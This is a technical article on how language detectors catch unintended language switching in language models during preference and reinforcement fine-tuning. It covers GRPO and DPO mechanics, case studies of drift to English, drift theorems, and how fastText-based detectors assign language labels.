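# Language-identification checks for unintended language switching during preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

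## What language switching is and what the checks compare

Language switching occurs when a language model writes in a language other than the one its user or developer wanted. It can appear or become more common during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a narrower signal such as human preferences or automatically checked answers. To catch it, developers run samples of the model's output through a language detector, a program that labels the language of a text, usually with a score. They then compare that label with the language the text should have been in.

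*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a study of models trained on translated school arithmetic, includes two Korean mathematics questions that illustrate language switching. For a question about the combined age of two brothers, the model worked in Korean in one attempt and entirely in English in another, starting with "Let's break this down step by step". It reached 32 both times. For a question about when a lemon tree will pay for itself, the model mixed the languages within one reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The step headings are in English ("Initial Investment", "Time to Break Even") and the sentences under them are in Korean. A trace can also switch partway through and stay in the new language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes a Chinese trace that does this,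 switching to English at "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product".

### Three sizes of the fault

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) sort such errors by extent. Given an Arabic prompt, a model may respond wholly in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or insert single English words into Arabic sentences. The last two produce mixed-language output, a single response with text in two or more languages.

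Unintended switching can affect a whole response, a line or a single word, and each needs a different check. One label for the whole response is enough to catch a response that is English throughout. To catch stray lines, the program must first split the response into lines. Stray words are too short for ordinary detectors, so Marchisio and colleagues wrote separate rules for them. Models also differ in the kind of switching they show. In their tests, none of the responses to Korean prompts from Llama 3 70B Instruct, a 2024 model, passed the line check. Mixtral 8x7B, from the same period, did better on that check, but in languages with non-Latin scripts, about a quarter of its responses that passed still contained an isolated English word.

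In long reasoning traces, a switch can be longer than a line but much shorter than the whole response. A trace of a hundred sentences with an "island" of five English ones in the middle is still 95% in the right language, so the switch barely changes a single ratio for the trace. For this reason, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek reasoning, counted switches using hand labels for every sentence in about 150 traces per condition.

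Marchisio and colleagues call language switching "language confusion", while others call it "language mixing". *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* uses "cross-lingual collapse" for cases where training pushes the whole trace into the model's strongest language.

### What does not count as switching

People who speak two languages often alternate between them within a conversation or a sentence. Linguists call this code-switching, and it is not an error. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) study language changes that nobody asked for, whereas work on code-switching mostly uses text by people who switched on purpose. An automatic check cannot rely on this distinction because the text doesn't show whether a switch was intended. The same English word in a Japanese sentence may be a mistake or the normal way to write it. Marchisio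 and colleagues give the example of a Japanese user who writes "AI" in Latin letters, as Japanese writers do.

So a check has to approximate intention by excluding some kinds of text. An established loanword counts as part of the target language. Quotations are also excluded, since a German essay on an English poem may well contain English lines. To handle names and acronyms, Marchisio and colleagues removed capitalised words from the English dictionary they search with, since many of those are proper nouns. They also dropped prompts about American parks, presidents and brands, because correct responses would have been full of English names. Formulas and program code matter more in mathematics. Li and colleagues treat both as language-neutral, so a Chinese paragraph full of LaTeX, the notation in which models write formulas, still counts as Chinese. They define a switch as starting at the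 first ordinary word in the other language.

Many cases are still hard to classify. Chinese traces in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* mention Dijkstra's algorithm in Latin letters, as a mathematician writing in Chinese might. English step headings in a Korean solution are harder to justify as normal usage. Both raise the measured share of English words, and the paper identifies them as the main reason that share stays above zero in models that otherwise keep to the language of the question.

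### The target language and who sets it

A detector identifies the language a text is in. To decide whether that language is a fault, a check must compare it with the target language, the language the output should be in, which has to be determined separately.

The target language is usually implied by the prompt. Someone who writes in Turkish expects a reply in Turkish without saying so. An explicit instruction overrides this, as when an English prompt ends with a request to reply in Turkish. Models do worse in the second case. In tests by Marchisio and colleagues, Command R kept every checked line in the target language in 98.6% of responses when the prompt set the target implicitly, and in 68.1% when an English prompt asked for another language. The figures for GPT-4o were 98.9% and 92.4%. These models date from 2024 and the levels are out of date, but a check that samples only prompts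 with an implicit target can miss many language switches.

The target language may itself be a guess. When Cohere and LG CNS built LuckyStar 111B, a Korean-English model for business use, they classified the language of each training prompt in advance and discarded the ambiguous ones, according to *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026). Without a step like this, a correct response looks like an error when its prompt has the wrong language label.

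Users often have no expectation about the language of the reasoning trace, so the developer chooses it. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trains models under two different rewards, one for reasoning in English and one for reasoning in the language of the question. The LuckyStar developers wanted English traces with Korean answers to Korean prompts because the model solved more problems in early experiments when it reasoned in English. It solved 93.6% of Korean prompts from MATH 500, a set of competition-style problems, when it reasoned in English and 85.6% when it reasoned in Korean. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the figures were 69.3% and 50.9%. A check that expected Korean throughout would have flagged the English traces that the developers trained the model to produce.

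The trace and the answer therefore need separate targets and scores. Shafique and Marchisio told models to think and answer in each of eight languages, then labelled the two parts independently. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never produced an Arabic trace when asked for one, at any of four difficulty levels. Yet even on the hardest problems, at least 90% of its answers were in the requested language for all eight languages. A single label for both parts would mostly reflect the trace, which is longer, and this model would have failed the check.

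Models that are free to reason in any language can still answer in the wrong one. Shafique and Marchisio also tested two models with only the language of the answer fixed. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell below 90% answer consistency in six of the eight languages, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning did so in seven. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) contrasts a training method that enforces only the language of the final answer with M-Thinker, which also checks the language of the thinking.

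### Whether a mixed trace is a fault at all

Few would dispute that language switching in the final answer is a problem, since the user has to read it. There is disagreement about whether it is also a problem in the reasoning trace, and *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes its effect on performance as still debated.

The main argument against mixing languages is that it makes the reasoning trace harder for people to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward for keeping the trace in one language, which the developers added after an earlier version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese. The reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but they kept it because people prefer a trace they can read. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* adds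 that a trace outside the user's language can also hinder auditing, teaching and localisation, which all rely on somebody being able to follow the steps.

Li and colleagues argue that language mixing can help the model. QwQ-32B-Preview switched language in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese MATH500 prompts, and when they blocked every English word during generation, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. This is the best causal evidence that mixing helps, though part of the loss may come from forcing the model away from the text it would normally write. On fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, however, the model did better when restricted to Chinese than when generating freely. Li and colleagues conclude that the way the model switches on its own is suboptimal, which seems fair.

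Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, deliberately trained models on traces that reason in English but keep names, quotations and key terms from the question in Korean. On translated mathematics problems, Gemma-3-4B scored 55.8 after training on mixed traces, 48.1 after English ones and 25.6 after Korean ones. A second model, Kanana-1.5-8B, did slightly better on the same problems with English traces than with mixed ones (60.5 against 57.4). These results concern planned mixing and are little evidence about switches that arise unplanned in training. *x1* (2026) examines unplanned mixing and finds that responses in which it increased had slightly better outcomes than those in which it decreased, but this is only a correlation.

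The evidence supports deciding beforehand what a trace should look like, rather than treating every mixed trace as damage. Son and colleagues did this with a filter that kept a trace only if Korean characters made up between 5% and 20% of it. A developer who tolerates some mixing can similarly set a permitted range for a trace check. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planned study that will assign trace language and answer language separately and record mixing as an outcome, without presuming that it is harmful.

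### The kinds of training involved

Three kinds of fine-tuning matter here, and developers often run them one after another, as the LuckyStar team did.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses by raising the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) in them. The model also learns which language to use from these examples. The LuckyStar developers used examples for 20,000 Korean prompts to teach their model to write its trace in English and its answer in Korean.

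Preference tuning uses pairs: one response that a person or program chose, and one that it rejected, for the same prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on a fixed collection of such pairs and does not sample from the model along the way. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, it computes a margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]$$

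Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. Training increases $m$ by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for language. The LuckyStar developers used DPO to reduce wordiness, with short answers as the chosen responses and long ones as the rejected, but any other difference between the two responses also affects the margin.

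Reinforcement fine-tuning lets the model write its own responses and rewards the good ones. Each sampled response is a rollout. In mathematics the reward is often simply 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method in *DeepSeek-R1*, samples several rollouts for the same prompt (sixteen, in that case) and scores each against the rest of its group. A rollout with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

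$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and std is the standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four rollouts answer the question about the brothers' ages and two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the right answers get +1 while the wrong ones get −1. If one of the right answers is in Korean and the other in English, both still get +1.

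The GRPO objective also contains a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. The penalty discourages all changes in the model's output, including changes of language, but its strength depends on its weight. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a weight of 0.001 and a new reference copy every 400 steps.

### The check as a chain of steps

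Language drift is a rise in language switching over the course of training, so detecting it requires repeating the same measurement at intervals. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) carry out the full measurement on rollouts from a GRPO run. They want reasoning traces in the user's language because a mismatch can undermine comprehension and trust. Other checks follow much the same steps.

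1. Sample responses from the model. Under GRPO the rollouts already exist. Under DPO the training data are fixed pairs, so the developer has to generate responses separately, from prompts whose target language is known.
2. Clean the text. Wang and colleagues strip out mathematical content with pattern-matching rules. If trace and answer have different targets, this is also the moment to separate them, which Shafique and Marchisio do at the marker that closes the thinking part.
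3. Split what remains into units. Wang and colleagues cut at line breaks and treat each line as one reasoning step. Other checks keep the whole response together or go down to single words.
4. Label each unit with a detector. Every line comes out as target language, other language, or no language at all, the last being for lines that held nothing but a formula. Marchisio and colleagues label only lines of more than four words, because their detector is less precise on shorter ones.
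5. Aggregate the labels into one number. Take a Korean trace of fourteen lines, four of them pure formula, with nine of the other ten in Korean. Wang and colleagues leave the formula lines out of the count and would score it at 90%. Under the stricter rule of Marchisio and colleagues, one wrong line fails the whole response.
6. Compare the number with a threshold. In their evaluation Wang and colleagues accept a trace as consistent from 90% upwards, which leaves room for a few stray words.
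7. Act on the result. The developer may log it, raise an alarm or stop the run. The result can also feed back into training: Wang and colleagues pay a correct response a reward of 1.1 instead of 1 if its trace clears the threshold then in force, and one variant in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* discards any rollout in which at least half the words are English and samples a new one.

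## Why fine-tuning can change the language a model writes in

Training can change the language a model writes in without rewarding any language directly, because language may correlate with something the training does reward. If a model solves more problems when it writes in English, rewarding correct solutions also, in effect, rewards writing in English.

### How a correctness reward favours one language

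Suppose a model in GRPO training gets a question in Ukrainian and samples eight rollouts. Four are in Ukrainian, and two of them reach the right answer. The other four are in English, and three of them are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Every correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.375/0.484 ≈ +0.77 and every wrong one gets −0.625/0.484 ≈ −1.29, whatever its language. The totals for each language nevertheless differ:

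$$\text{Ukrainian: } 2(0.775) + 2(-1.291) \approx -1.03 \qquad \text{English: } 3(0.775) + 1(-1.291) \approx +1.03$$

Overall, the update makes Ukrainian rollouts less likely and English ones more likely. It reinforces the two correct Ukrainian rollouts, but the two wrong ones outweigh them.

The same sum works for any group. Let $n_T$ rollouts be in the target language and $n_E$ in English, with shares $p_T$ and $p_E$ of them correct. If the group has $G$ rollouts and its rewards have standard deviation $s$, the advantages of the target-language rollouts add up to

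$$S_T = \frac{n_T\, n_E\,(p_T - p_E)}{G\, s}$$

and those of the English rollouts to the opposite. If the model is equally accurate in both languages, the total is zero. It is also zero if all eight rollouts are in Ukrainian, however much better the model would have done in English. A single English rollout is enough to change that. If seven Ukrainian rollouts include three correct ones and the only English rollout is correct, the English one gets +1 and the Ukrainian ones together get −1. These totals are only a rough guide to the update, which also depends on how easily training can shift the probabilities of each rollout's tokens.

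Marchisio and colleagues found that language switching gets worse at high sampling temperatures, which make a model pick less likely tokens more often. They ran their own tests at a temperature of 0.3, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* reports a temperature of 1 for its rollouts. A model that seldom switches in ordinary use may therefore switch often enough in training to give GRPO some English rollouts to reinforce.

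A simplified model that treats language as one choice, with probability $q$ of English, also suggests how the change would unfold. Expected reward is $q\,p_E + (1-q)\,p_T$, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of English is $q(1-q)(p_E - p_T)$. With an accuracy gap of 0.25, the slope is about 0.005 when 2% of rollouts are in English and 0.0625 when half are. The switch would therefore start slowly, speed up, and slow down again once little of the target language was left. Even if the accuracy gap later reversed, going back would be slow because few groups would still contain both languages.

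### Switching in mathematics training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of language mixing after reinforcement fine-tuning. Its developers skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained a base model directly, with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing of English and Chinese to the base model's training on several languages, mainly those two. This explains which languages appeared, but not why reinforcement fine-tuning would encourage mixing them.

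The case is suggestive, but it cannot show how switching develops. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, later retitled *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, that the DeepSeek report does not quantify the extent or direction of the drift. They measured it while training Llama-3.2-3B Instruct with GRPO on a Ukrainian translation of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At each stage they computed the target-word ratio, which is the share of words in the rollouts that belong to the target language. Between steps 100 and 250, the Ukrainian share fell sharply and English took over, while accuracy on Ukrainian test questions rose sharply. In one pair of examples, the model reasons in Ukrainian at step 100 and gets the answer wrong, then reasons in English at step 200 and gets it right.

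After training, only 0.3% of the words in the model's answers to Ukrainian test questions were Ukrainian, and its accuracy had risen by 17.1 points to 70.9%. The first version of the paper reports that the Ukrainian share fell by 97.6 points. The main table of the latest version reports a fall of 82.6 points, although an appendix still has the old figure. If the newer figure is right, about 17% of the words were already not Ukrainian before training, so some rollouts were probably in English from the start. When Park and colleagues added a reward for Ukrainian text, the Ukrainian share stayed high and accuracy rose less, which supports the view that the correctness reward was driving the switch.

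The latest version also adds OLMo 2 models and two larger models. The table below shows GSM8K results from both versions. The values before training were calculated by subtracting the reported changes from the values after training, and Llama's starting ratio for Ukrainian is the newer figure.

| Model | Language of questions | Accuracy before → after (%) | Accuracy on English questions before (%) | Target-word ratio before → after (%) |
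|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0 → 69.4 | 80.1 | 95.5 → 94.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Korean | 46.8 → 61.3 | 80.1 | 90.5 → 82.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 80.2 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 73.8 | 98.8 → 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Korean | 6.6 → 46.5 | 70.8 | 93.7 → 14.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Chinese | 49.7 → 83.3 | 82.2 | 81.2 → 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 68.3 → 76.2 | – | 97.1 → 92.4 |

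The choice of model evidently affects drift at least as much as the language does. With Llama-3.2-3B, drift was slight in Chinese, moderate in Korean and nearly total in Ukrainian, which fits the first version's conclusion that drift depends on how well resourced a language is. The other rows do not fit that conclusion, since OLMo-2-7B stopped writing in Chinese while Qwen-2.5-1.5B continued to write in Ukrainian.

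The accuracy gap alone does not explain the differences either. Qwen scored 39 points lower on Ukrainian questions than on English ones and still did not switch. Based on the GRPO formula, this may be because almost all of Qwen's words were Ukrainian at the start, leaving hardly any English rollouts to reinforce. OLMo-2-1B also started with a high Korean ratio, but its gap was 64 points, so even a few English rollouts would probably have earned clearly higher rewards than the Korean ones. This explanation is based on only seven runs, and a ratio of words is only a rough guide to the number of English rollouts, but it fits the table better than either resource level or accuracy gap alone.

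Harder training problems made the switch more likely. Qwen-2.5-1.5B still wrote mostly in Korean after 1,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, with a ratio of 94% on GSM8K test questions and 88% on MATH500. When Park and colleagues mixed in harder problems from SimpleRL-Zoo, the ratios were 89% and 69% after 1,000 steps. After 2,000 steps they had fallen to 14.5% and 2.1%, while accuracy on MATH500 had risen from 25.7% to 46.7%. Longer training may account for part of the difference between the GSM8K run and the 2,000-step results, but the ratios were already lower with the harder problems at 1,000 steps. A plausible explanation is that many groups are entirely correct on easy problems and so give no advantage to either language, while on hard problems the model's weaker Korean leads to more wrong answers.

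They also ran supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, using worked solutions translated into Korean. The Korean ratio then stayed at 94.5% on MATH500 even with the harder problems included. Accuracy was 30.9%, compared with 46.7% for the GRPO model that had switched to English.

Park and colleagues also tested where the extra accuracy came from. They gave OLMo-2-7B each GSM8K question in English and in Chinese, before and after training it on Chinese questions. The share it solved only in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. They conclude that the model had learned to use its stronger English reasoning on Chinese questions. In support, they note that the trained model also solved the English versions of 95.7% of the problems it solved in Chinese. But that figure was already about 94% before training (46.4 out of 49.5), so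 it adds little. The fall in English-only successes and the near disappearance of Chinese from the output are better evidence.

The first version also called the collapse largely irreversible, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. It comes from a second round of GRPO, on Korean GSM8K, for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose Korean ratio fell steeply. The description of that round doesn't mention a language reward. If there was none, the second round repeated the pressure that causes switching and was unlikely to reverse it. The experiment does show that Korean questions alone are not enough to restore Korean reasoning.

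### When English is easier to reward

English can also earn more reward without making a model better at solving problems. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at the Indian company Gnani.AI in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*. Their model covers English and eight Indian languages. Supervised fine-tuning produced a checkpoint called SFT-INIT, which wrote in the requested script in 93.5% to 99.1% of cases. They then trained it with GRPO on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, workplace tasks that use software tools, and structured outputs that must match a given data format. None of the rewards had a language term. They released the resulting model, called RL-BASE.

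The clearest change appeared on XQuAD-Indic, a test in which the model reads a passage in an Indian language and answers with words from it. The share of answers written in English rose from 8.7% for SFT-INIT to 91.7% for RL-BASE, evaluated after 40 steps. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 36.5 to 17.2, but it rose from 67.2 to 78.9 on the English version. More lenient grading that accepted full prose changed the scores by at most 0.24 points, so strict grading does not explain the drop.

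RL-BASE could still write Indian languages after training, as its score for translating into them more than doubled, from 14.6 to 36.3 out of 100. The switch on XQuAD-Indic therefore seems tied to the type of task, and a check that sampled only translation prompts could have missed it. The main comparison is based on a single training run.

To see whether the rewards favoured English, Raj and colleagues examined groups of rollouts in which the same prompt had produced some answers in Latin script and some in an Indian script. Across 1,148 such groups, the mean reward within a group was on average 0.168 higher for the Latin-script answers, with a 95% interval from 0.149 to 0.187. The difference was 0.259 for structured outputs and 0.248 for workplace tasks, but only 0.0006 for mathematics.

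At Gnani.AI, answers in Latin script were no more often correct on mathematics problems, which sets this case apart from the arithmetic experiments of Park and colleagues. The advantage of Latin script came from tasks that a model can pass with data fields and English tool names, without writing a sentence in Hindi or Tamil. A model trained on such tasks could learn that English output is safe and start answering Hindi readers' questions in English. Raj and colleagues suggest uneven reward coverage across languages as an explanation that still needs testing.

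The 0.168 difference is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Script may not be the cause, because answers to the same prompt in different scripts can also differ in correctness, length and format. The figure covers only answers of at least 20 characters, and without that filter the difference falls to 0.066. Most of the groups come from early in training. Answers in Latin script also aren't necessarily in English, since the supervised training data included Indian languages written in Latin letters.

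The GRPO mechanism would, however, have most of its effect early in training. In fresh samples from later checkpoints, 1.7% of groups contained both scripts at step 20, 0.9% at step 30 and none at step 40. Without mixed groups, neither script could receive a higher reward than the other within a group, so the rewards could no longer push the model back.

### Preference pairs that differ in language

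DPO can have a similar effect. Every response $y$ is in some language $\ell$, so its probability splits into the probability of choosing that language and the probability of the particular text given the language:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \log \pi(\ell\mid x) + \log \pi(y\mid x,\ell)$$

With this substitution, the DPO margin contains a part that depends only on the languages $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ of the chosen and rejected responses:

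$$m_{\text{lang}} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\ell_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\ell_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\ell_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\ell_r\mid x)}\right]$$

If both responses are in the same language, the two terms cancel. If they are in different languages, the model can increase the margin by changing how often it uses each language, without learning what made the chosen response better.

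When a Korean prompt has a chosen response in English and a rejected one in Korean, training can lower the DPO loss just by making the model answer in English more often. For example, a reference model might answer such prompts in English 10% of the time and in Korean 90%. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training reverses those shares but changes nothing else, the language part of the margin m becomes 0.1 × (ln 9 + ln 9) ≈ 0.44, and the DPO loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls from 0.69 to 0.50. The loss falls even if the annotator preferred the English response because it was more accurate.

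If the labels are swapped, the same calculation trains the model to answer in Korean. The direction of the change therefore depends on which language is chosen more often across the dataset, and developers can count this before training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a similar precaution for length. The developers kept chosen and rejected responses at comparable lengths across the dataset to limit length bias in the reward model they trained on those pairs. That model also scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, so its scores did not directly reward or penalize the language of the trace.

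There is little evidence that preference tuning causes language switching in practice, and what there is suggests the opposite. Marchisio and colleagues list preference tuning among the methods that partly reduce switching, along with multilingual supervised fine-tuning and example responses in the prompt. They also found that instruction-tuned models centred on English switch more. Both findings are consistent with the calculation above, in which the effect depends on the data.

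In a second round of the Gnani.AI work, Raj and colleagues trained RL-BASE with GRPO against a judge model. The judge had learned from preference pairs, 72.4% of them from Gnani.AI's data for Indian languages. In one configuration, which had no reward for script, 43.7% of the XQuAD-Indic answers were at least half in Indic characters after 50 steps, whereas RL-BASE had written 91.7% of its answers in English. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough. A single checkpoint can also be misleading, because in a parallel run with extra reward terms the Indic share rose from 11.2% at step 40 to 53.1% at step 50. Still, a preference signal seems to have moved this model back towards the user's language.

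### Whether drift is unavoidable

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, approach the problem through proofs. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, the kind of training that pays for checked answers. They use "language drift" more broadly than a rise in language switching, to mean any movement away from human language, including odd grammar and words with shifted meanings. For a model $\pi$ they define it as

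$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for prompt $x$, and $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's. Nobody can compute $P^{(HL)}$, so the proofs treat it as fixed but unknown. A footnote expresses doubt that mixing languages counts as drift in this sense, since bilingual people do it too.

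According to the first theorem, drift under RLVR has no upper limit. The proof uses a sequence of models that put more and more probability on the correct answer, preceded by the trace that people would be least likely to write. The reward never falls along the sequence, while the divergence grows without bound. A correctness reward therefore permits any amount of drift, but the theorem does not show that training will produce it, because it counts any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls as a training run. It also leaves out the KL penalty that many GRPO runs include.

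The second theorem implies that drift during supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit, which depends on the training data and the starting model. That limit can still be very high, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a supervised run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. For example, training on Ukrainian questions with English solutions would be consistent with the theorem and would still teach the model to switch languages.

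Their experiments test a narrower idea, that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour to solve a task. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K in English, using both RLVR and supervised fine-tuning, with five random seeds each. Other models read part of each trace, without the question, and tried to guess the answer it was leading to. RLVR traces were harder to follow than supervised ones for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen. Qwen was also the only one of the three that could already solve many of the problems before training.

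The experiments did not measure switching between languages, and the idea behind them does not fit that case well. OLMo-2-7B could already solve 82% of the GSM8K questions in English before Park and colleagues trained it on the Chinese ones, so switching to English drew on an existing skill. Sullivan and Koller call this behaviour sharpening and expect little drift from it, yet the model almost completely stopped writing in Chinese.

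The third theorem, which bears most directly on language checks, is that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot limit drift without also limiting performance, and suggest that this may explain why DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced accuracy. They do not establish how much performance is lost, and they report no experiment on it.

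The proof depends only on the answers. People sometimes get a problem wrong, so a model that never does is infinitely far from $P^{(HL)}$, whatever its traces look like. Suppose people solve a problem 70% of the time, and a model's traces for each answer are distributed exactly like the ones people write before that answer. If the model is right with probability $q$, its drift is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{q} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{1-q}$$

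This is 0.78 at 99% accuracy and 1.46 at 99.9%, and it goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%. Yet a person might have written any of the traces.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if accuracy rises while the traces stay the same, the model must be writing wrong reasoning before right answers, so its words no longer mean what they did. That is a fair point about problems people can hardly ever solve, but in the example the model writes the correct human solutions more often.

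The theorem also does not imply that keeping a model in its target language must reduce accuracy. A model that always reasoned in fluent Ukrainian and always gave the right answer would earn the maximum reward. Developers have measured real losses in accuracy, but these more likely occurred because their models were worse at reasoning in the target language. Better training in that language could reduce the gap.

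## How automatic language detectors reach a label

Most language detectors learn from labelled text how common short runs of characters are in each language, then label a new text by the runs it contains. Many use fastText, a simple, open-source linear text classifier. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) reported that fastText was often as accurate as deep networks and could train on a billion words within ten minutes.

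### One sentence through a fastText classifier

The example below uses the Spanish sentence "la suma es doce" ("the sum is twelve") and the settings of GlotLID, a fastText detector for more than 1,600 languages (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023).

1. Cut the text into pieces. The program marks the edges of each word, which turns "suma" into "<suma>", and collects every run of two to five characters, such as "<s", "um" and "suma>". This gives 14 runs for "suma" and 40 for the sentence. Each whole word also counts as a piece if it was frequent enough in the training data, so there are up to 44 pieces.
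2. Look up a vector for each piece, a list of 256 numbers that training has adjusted. A hash function assigns the character runs to a table with a million rows. Even a run that never occurred in training therefore gets a vector, though it may share it with an unrelated run.
3. Average all the vectors into one vector $h$. The order of the words has no effect on the result.
4. Compute a score for each language $\ell$ by multiplying $h$ with that language's own weights: $z_\ell = w_\ell \cdot h$.
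5. Convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

$$P(\ell \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{z_\ell}}{\sum_{k\in\Lambda} e^{z_k}}$$

The label set $\Lambda$ contains every language the detector can identify. Suppose a toy detector with four labels computes raw scores of 6 for Spanish, 4 for Catalan, 3 for Portuguese and 0 for English. The softmax turns these into 84%, 11%, 4% and 0.2%, and the detector returns Spanish with a score of 0.84. The detector has no access to what the words mean. "Doce" is a word in both Spanish and Portuguese, where it means "sweet", so most of the evidence for Spanish has to come from the other words.

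fastText's own ready-made detector, lid.176, has a different last step. According to *fastText lid218e*, a page about a related model, lid.176 uses a hierarchical softmax. This arranges the labels in a tree and multiplies the probabilities of the branches that lead to each one, which is faster when there are many labels. The shares still add up to 1.

### Why every input gets some language

*What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz et al., 2026) describes closed-set identification as assigning a text one language from a fixed set. A softmax over a closed set always gives some label the highest score, even when the text's language is not in the set. Without its Spanish label, the toy detector would label the same sentence Catalan, with a score of 0.72.

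The softmax output also doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall. If all four scores fell by 10, the shares would stay the same. A string of symbols that fits every language badly can therefore get as high a share for one language as an ordinary sentence does.

GlotLID's training data for Cherokee contained no text in the Cherokee syllabary, so the model gave sentences in that script nearly equal probabilities for several unrelated scripts, including Chinese, Japanese and Thai. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), Cherokee was the largest source of false Mandarin labels.

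Kargaran and colleagues recommend a probability threshold, below which the program returns "undetermined" instead of a language. They measured its effect on the false positive rate and F1. The false positive rate is the share of texts in other languages that wrongly get a given label. F1 combines precision (the share of texts given a label that are in that language) and recall (the share of texts in a language that get its label). On the UDHR, a threshold of 0.5 cut GlotLID's average false positive rate from 0.15% to 0.07% and lowered F1 only from 0.750 to 0.734. A threshold helps when the probabilities are spread out, as with Cherokee, but the toy detector's false Catalan label would easily pass it.

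Developers can also shorten the label set, since they usually know which languages a model is likely to write. GlotLID's repository describes an option for this. In tests by Kargaran and colleagues, the F1 of Google's CLD3 detector on the UDHR rose from 0.544 to 0.922 when the detector could choose only among the languages in the test. Part of that gain came from also leaving out texts in other languages. During training, a short list can hide a switch, because a detector with only Korean and English labels has to give a Chinese trace one of them.

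A check can fail even when the detector is right, because detectors use different codes for the same language. CLD3 labels Hebrew "iw", while the current standard code is "he", so a program that compares the codes without converting them would reject every correct Hebrew response. Detectors also divide languages differently. If the target is Arabic and the detector has separate labels for Egyptian and Standard Arabic, the developer can add the two labels' probabilities.

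### When a score is a probability

A score of 0.84 can be read as an 84% chance that the label is right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 84% of the labels with that score are correct. Training encourages calibration on text like the training data, but this may not carry over to a model's reasoning traces. Meister and colleagues cite earlier findings that detectors become less accurate and less well calibrated when accents are left out, as writers of French or Vietnamese sometimes do.

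Scores from different tools also mean different things. Kargaran and colleagues found GlotLID's calibration acceptable, but they excluded the detector Franc because it usually scores its top language at 1.0 and several others close to 1.0. They tested CLD3 at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, but used 0.3 and 0.5 for the fastText models because 0.7 removed too many labels.

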